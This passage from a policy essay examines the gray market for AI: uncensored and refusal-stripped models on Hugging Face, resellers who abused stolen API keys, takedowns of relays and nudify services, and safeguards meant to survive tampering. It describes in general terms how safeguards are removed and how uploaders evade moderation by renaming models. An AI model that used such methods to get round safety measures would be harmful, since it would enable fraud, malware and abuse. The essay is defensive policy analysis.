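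Governments can also force a company to withdraw a model. iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reports that Anthropic did this after a US export control order, also in June. A withdrawal resembles NBC's departure from iTunes much more closely than a delayed release does. Researchers with access to relay records could compare requests for Claude before and after the withdrawal, using requests for GPT models as the control. They would have to exclude relays that lost their own supply.

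### Where the two sides differ

People who favor tightening access tend to think few users will leave for the gray market, while people who favor widening it tend to think many will. The NBC study makes it hard to argue that nobody will leave, at least if the unofficial product is good and free. It is much less useful for estimating how many will leave after a refusal, when a rival chatbot may be easy to reach.

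They also disagree about how much harm a restriction prevents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tighter filter displaces 1,000 users, who each lose an average of $25 a year to fraud and malware, or $25,000 a year in total. If the filter also reduces the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by one in 100,000, it prevents an average of $100,000 in damage a year and is worth having. It probably isn't worth having if it prevents only a few crude phishing emails.

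The result also depends on how easily attackers can replace the official model. Amodei argues that the chance of misuse depends on the safeguards developers build, but people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. If an open model would let nine out of ten would-be attackers go ahead anyway, the filter in this example would prevent only $10,000 in damage, less than the displaced users would lose.

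Some restrictions are still useful when a close substitute exists. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, so defenders with early access to a closed model have about half a year to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers can use a comparable open one. This is a good reason to give the model to as many trustworthy defenders as possible during that time. The head start is less useful if approval takes months, or if the people who run the vulnerable systems are slow to install the fixes.

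## Policies that act on unofficial supply

Changing its own rules does not give a company control over files already on a model hub or accounts already for sale. Hubs, courts, regulators and developers of open-weight models can act on that supply more directly. Some of their measures protect people who buy unrestricted AI, and others protect people those buyers might harm.

### What Hugging Face removes

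Hugging Face bans content according to its purpose. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, which archives the policy as it stood in May 2026, lists anything "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", along with content meant to generate malicious code. These rules are hard to apply to an uncensored model, which may write malware on request even if its maker altered it to write crime novels.

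In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 with the words "for offensive cyber" in its name. Stokel-Walker found that in November the same account was still offering another altered version, whose name was the same except that it left out those words. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other accounts were openly advertising models for attacks, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it had removed only one of the models.

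The label may have mattered more than the model, but one removal is too little evidence to be sure. Uploaders can easily evade a rule based on labels by choosing a blander name. The rule still has some value because beginners rely on names to find attack tools.

According to *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, GitHub considers not only a project's name but also how people configure and market it, what its documentation contains, which sites it links to and what kind of help its maintainers give. GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* forbid direct support for unlawful attacks but can allow tools that also have a legitimate purpose. This broader review is harder to evade than a check of names alone, because someone who renames a project may still link to a crime forum. It also takes much more staff time, and Hugging Face would have thousands of models to review.

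Hugging Face relies partly on complaints, and its *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. The discussion can alert people about to download the file, but someone who finds a model made to produce sexual images of them may not want to complain in public.

Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that consent is central to the company's policy. This principle suits sexual deepfakes, which show an identifiable person who has not agreed to them. It is less helpful for a text model that will answer anything, because no particular person has withheld consent.

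Enforcement has been patchy even for deepfakes. In July 2025, the news site Transformer sent Hugging Face links to models for making pornographic images of celebrities. Hugging Face removed some of the models but did not ban the most prolific uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A year later, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) described tests by a European watchdog in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when plainly asked.

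Regulators can push a hub to tighten its terms. In November 2025, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after warnings about child abuse images. Uploaders must now take steps to reduce the risk that others will use their models to make such images or pro-terrorist material. If Hugging Face fails to enforce this rule, the regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

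ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* shows that the rule was still in the policy in August 2026. Removing a model's refusals without adding another safeguard arguably increases both risks, so a strict reading could exclude many uncensored models. Hugging Face doesn't seem to read the rule that way, since thousands of these models were still on the site in November.

### Should hubs remove uncensored models?

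People who want hubs to remove these models cite terrorism and cybercrime. NPR reports that members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of abliterated models in April 2026. One of them, Andy Ogles, warned afterwards that people could use such software to "build weapons of mass destruction". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, acknowledged to Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he saw a difference between that and offering the modified model to everybody.

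Opponents of these policies cite research, free expression and privacy. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing refusals, compares AI models to search engines and says a few companies should not be deciding what is acceptable. He told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structure forever".

The two sides also agree on some points. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language news article, reports that Woodward also considers unrestricted models effective tools for security professionals. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, accepts that they may have benefits but doubts that these outweigh the risks. Weidmann says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, but has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has measured the proportion.

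*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Hugging Face's security team turned to an open model after the July break-in. This is a good argument for letting people publish open weights, but a weaker one for hosting uncensored versions, because the team solved its problem with an ordinary model.

Opponents also argue that removal is futile because users can upload the files again, and there is good evidence that they will try. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment companies that it would ban models of real people. It gave uploaders a short time before removing the models. Users organized an archiving effort on the chat service Discord, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face that summer. Weidmann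 is already working to keep the refusal-removal tool available if hubs ban abliterated models.

The number of re-uploaded files doesn't show how many users followed them. A model that is hard to find may get far fewer downloads than one on Hugging Face, the main hub. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* argues that no single provider can enforce rules on open models, but also describes the alternatives to Hugging Face as far less widely used. Because 20 accounts are responsible for most downloads of uncensored models, Hugging Face could probably reduce casual use considerably, at least for a while.

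Another common argument is that anyone can now make an uncensored model. An AI security executive told NPR that a $400 laptop is enough. If so, banning the finished models will not stop many criminals, but it will not hinder researchers much either. The argument is weaker for the largest models, which are harder to alter without damage. A hub that removed only the most capable models and those advertised for attacks would therefore give up less legitimate use than one that also removed thousands of small models for fiction and role-play.

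Removing models from hubs could make downloading more dangerous for the people who continue. Hugging Face scans files and lets users warn one another, while a Telegram channel may do neither. IDC's old tests of software cracks found a much higher rate of malicious or unwanted software on peer-to-peer networks than on websites. Something similar could happen with models, though nobody has tested this.

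Instead of removing a model, Hugging Face could keep it out of search results or require an account to download it. Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers whose work led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn". Arditi would like researchers to look for ways to customize a model without removing all its safeguards.

### Lawsuits against sellers and orders against websites

Microsoft has sued a group of access resellers that it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members found customers' credentials on public websites and used them to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's. They altered what the services would do, then resold access with instructions for making banned content, including sexual images of celebrities.

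Microsoft filed its case in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, before it knew who the defendants were. The court let Microsoft seize a website important to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* still listed seven defendants as unknown. Microsoft was also preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in several countries, but its account doesn't mention any arrests.

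Microsoft describes the case as a powerful deterrent. Its evidence is that members of the group began blaming one another and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. The members were clearly alarmed, but that doesn't show that they or their customers left the trade. One person wrote to the lawyers that a relay in the network had more than 3,500 users, but the writer was accusing other people of crimes, so the number is weak evidence.

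Replacing the stolen credentials may have been as useful as suing. Microsoft slides published by NCSL, an association of US state legislatures, show that the company replaced 379 compromised API keys and told the affected customers. Replacing the keys stops resale through them even if no defendant can be brought to court, and lawful customers only have to update their software.

Google has also gone to court over criminals' use of AI. Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing* reports that in June 2026 a New York judge barred members of an alleged Chinese phishing operation from using Gemini and other AI tools. The members could presumably ignore the order and open new accounts, but American companies that serve them may comply with it.

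Regulators have acted more quickly against "nudify" services, which make fake nude images from ordinary photographs. After an official warning from eSafety in September 2025, a British company withdrew three such services from Australia, where they had received about 100,000 visits a month. eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia* reports that three more withdrew in 2026, but that the first three had returned under new owners with age checks.

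The age checks may keep out many children, which was the main purpose of the orders. They do not stop an adult from making a fake nude image of a colleague. eSafety has not published figures for visits to other services after the withdrawals, so it is hard to judge how many users moved to them. Some could have ended up on fake sites like the ones FIN7 used to spread infostealers.

The Australian government announced in September 2025 that it intended to ban nudify services, and the regulator still described the ban as an intention in June 2026. The United States has concentrated on the images. Its Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, websites that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Removal helps victims even if nobody can find the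 person who made the image, but the law does not restrict most of the tools.

### How much trade returns after a takedown

Lawsuits and orders usually shut down individual sellers, so their effect depends on how many customers switch to another seller. No one has measured this well for AI, but researchers have studied it in other illegal online trades.

*Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) covers more than two years of activity on 16 darknet markets, hidden websites that mostly sell drugs. American police closed Silk Road, the best-known market, in October 2013. Within months, total sales had recovered because buyers and sellers had moved to other markets.

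Takedowns had a clearer effect on "booters", services that knock websites offline for a fee. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) reports that attacks dropped only briefly after a single booter was closed. When the forum HackForums closed the section where booters advertised, attacks fell for 13 weeks. A coordinated FBI operation in December 2018, which included both arrests and takedowns, reduced attacks by a third for at least ten weeks. A drop of a third for ten weeks reduces the year's total by only about 6% if attacks then return to normal, so police would have to repeat such operations to have much effect.

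Studies of piracy also suggest that acting against many sites at once works better than acting against one. When British internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly found other ways to pirate. In November 2014, the providers blocked 53 sites. *Website Blocking Revisited* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2016) estimates that visits to those sites fell by 90% and that total piracy among the affected users fell by 22%. Their visits to paid streaming services rose by 6%. The film industry helps fund the researchers' center, which is a reason for some caution.

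Relays and jailbreak wrappers resemble booters in that customers lose the service when its server goes down. Removing an open-weight model from a hub mainly affects people who haven't downloaded it yet.

The piracy result may also overstate how well blocking relays would work. British viewers who lost a pirate site could subscribe to Netflix, but a student in Shanghai who loses a relay still can't buy official access to Claude. Blocking relays would probably work better where customers have an affordable official alternative. Shutting down wrappers may not reduce supply for long, since a competitor was advertising a replacement the day after WormGPT closed.

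### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers could make open-weight models harder to uncensor. One method is to simulate tampering during training, so that the model learns to keep refusing after somebody alters it. However, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) found that small changes to the tests could make apparently durable safeguards fail. Kuo and colleagues reported in 2026 that defenses against retraining were still susceptible to simple attacks. By July 2026, no developer of open-weight models had convincingly demonstrated refusals that outsiders could not remove.

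A more promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of further training, and did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. But they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

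Filtering is attractive because it doesn't depend on refusals. A novelist could use an uncensored version of a filtered model to write about a bioterrorist, and the model would contain little information about how to make the weapon. Filtering wouldn't protect the novelist from an infected file, but it could reduce the harm other users of the model might do.

Filtering training data is much less suitable for cybersecurity, because a model trained without information about vulnerabilities could not help anyone fix them. NPR cites a similar warning from the International AI Safety Report that features useful in medicine or research can also be used for harm. A much larger model might also infer some of the missing knowledge from related science. Filtering a new model also has no effect on older ones that people have already downloaded.

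Until durable safeguards exist, developers can test how weak theirs are. Some counterterrorism researchers want companies to try to remove their own models' safeguards before publishing the weights, and to report the results. If the safeguards are easy to remove and the model is very capable, the company could limit or cancel the release. Cancelling would hurt lawful users, who choose open models for price, privacy and control over their own systems.

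### Protecting people who buy anyway

Removing malware from hubs is probably the least controversial way to protect buyers. Speed matters because a malicious file may attract many downloads in a short time. HiddenLayer reports that the fake OpenAI repository reached Hugging Face's trending list before its removal. One of the two infected "uncensored" models in Düzgün's scan went up on November 22, and Faisal reports that downloads were still rising when the findings came out five days later.

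Removing a file from a hub doesn't help people who already have it. The hub could warn them, but only if it knows who they are, and people can download many models on Hugging Face without an account. Requiring an account would make warnings possible but take away some privacy.

Digital signatures could help with repackaged models by letting downloaders check that a file came from a particular publisher and that nobody has changed it since. Each person who converted a model would have to sign the new version and identify the signed original. A signature doesn't prove that the publisher is honest, so the person who uploaded the infected models could have signed them too. Signatures would be most useful when the publisher has a reputation to lose. Safe file formats are a useful addition because they prevent some attacks even if the publisher is a criminal.

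Customers of relays need proof of which model answered. The signed commands that Liu and colleagues recommend would not provide it, but a provider could also sign the model's name, the number of tokens and a digital fingerprint of the request it received. The customer's software could then detect a substituted model, a padded bill or hidden instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic have little reason to help the customers of relays they are trying to close, but the same signatures would protect people who use authorized resellers.

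A cheaper policy is to warn users plainly. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a public guide to the platform, explains that models sometimes contain unsafe code and that users can see scan results before downloading. This advice is useful even to people who are ignoring an AI company's rules. A similar warning about cracked AI clients could explain why they don't work, which would give users a practical reason not to download them.

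The booter study offers some evidence that warnings can work. British police bought search ads telling people who looked for booters that using them was illegal. Attacks in Britain stopped growing during the campaign, while those in the United States continued to rise. The ads warned about the law, not about fraud or malware, so the result mainly suggests that reaching people while they are searching is worthwhile.

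### When a safer market helps criminals

Fraud and malware harm buyers, but they also discourage some misuse. Cisco Talos thought scams were one reason criminals turned from chatbots sold for crime to jailbreaking mainstream models. If a guarantee made the unofficial products trustworthy, more people would buy them, including more criminals.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 buyers each face a 10% chance of losing $500, so their expected losses total $50,000. A reliable certificate for honest sellers halves the risk but attracts another 500 buyers. Expected losses fall to 1,500 × 0.05 × $500 = $37,500, a saving of $12,500. If 2% of buyers are criminals, ten of the new buyers are criminals. The saving disappears if each of those ten does $1,250 of harm, which is not much for a successful cyberattack.

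The conflict is smaller for some measures than for others. The effects in the table are judgments based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Measure | Likely effect on harm to buyers | Likely effect on harm by buyers | Main cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing malware from hubs | Falls | Little change | Occasional false alarms |
| Removing uncensored models from hubs | May rise for those who go elsewhere | May fall, mostly among beginners | Fewer models for fiction and research |
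| Closing relays and wrappers | Falls for those who stop, may rise for those who switch | Falls for a time | Loss of access where there is no official service |
| Replacing stolen keys | Little change | Falls | Updating software |
| Filtering training data | Little change | May fall for biological weapons | Less help with some biology |
| Proving which model answered | Falls | May rise | Very little |
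| Warning about fraud and malware | Falls | May fall | Very little |

Proof of which model answered a request and warnings about fraud both protect buyers, but proof makes the product more attractive, while an accurate warning persuades some people not to buy it, whether they are novelists or criminals. The more specific a warning is, the less it reduces demand, because it also helps people choose a seller. A public list of fraudulent sellers, for example, would help criminals as well as honest buyers avoid them.
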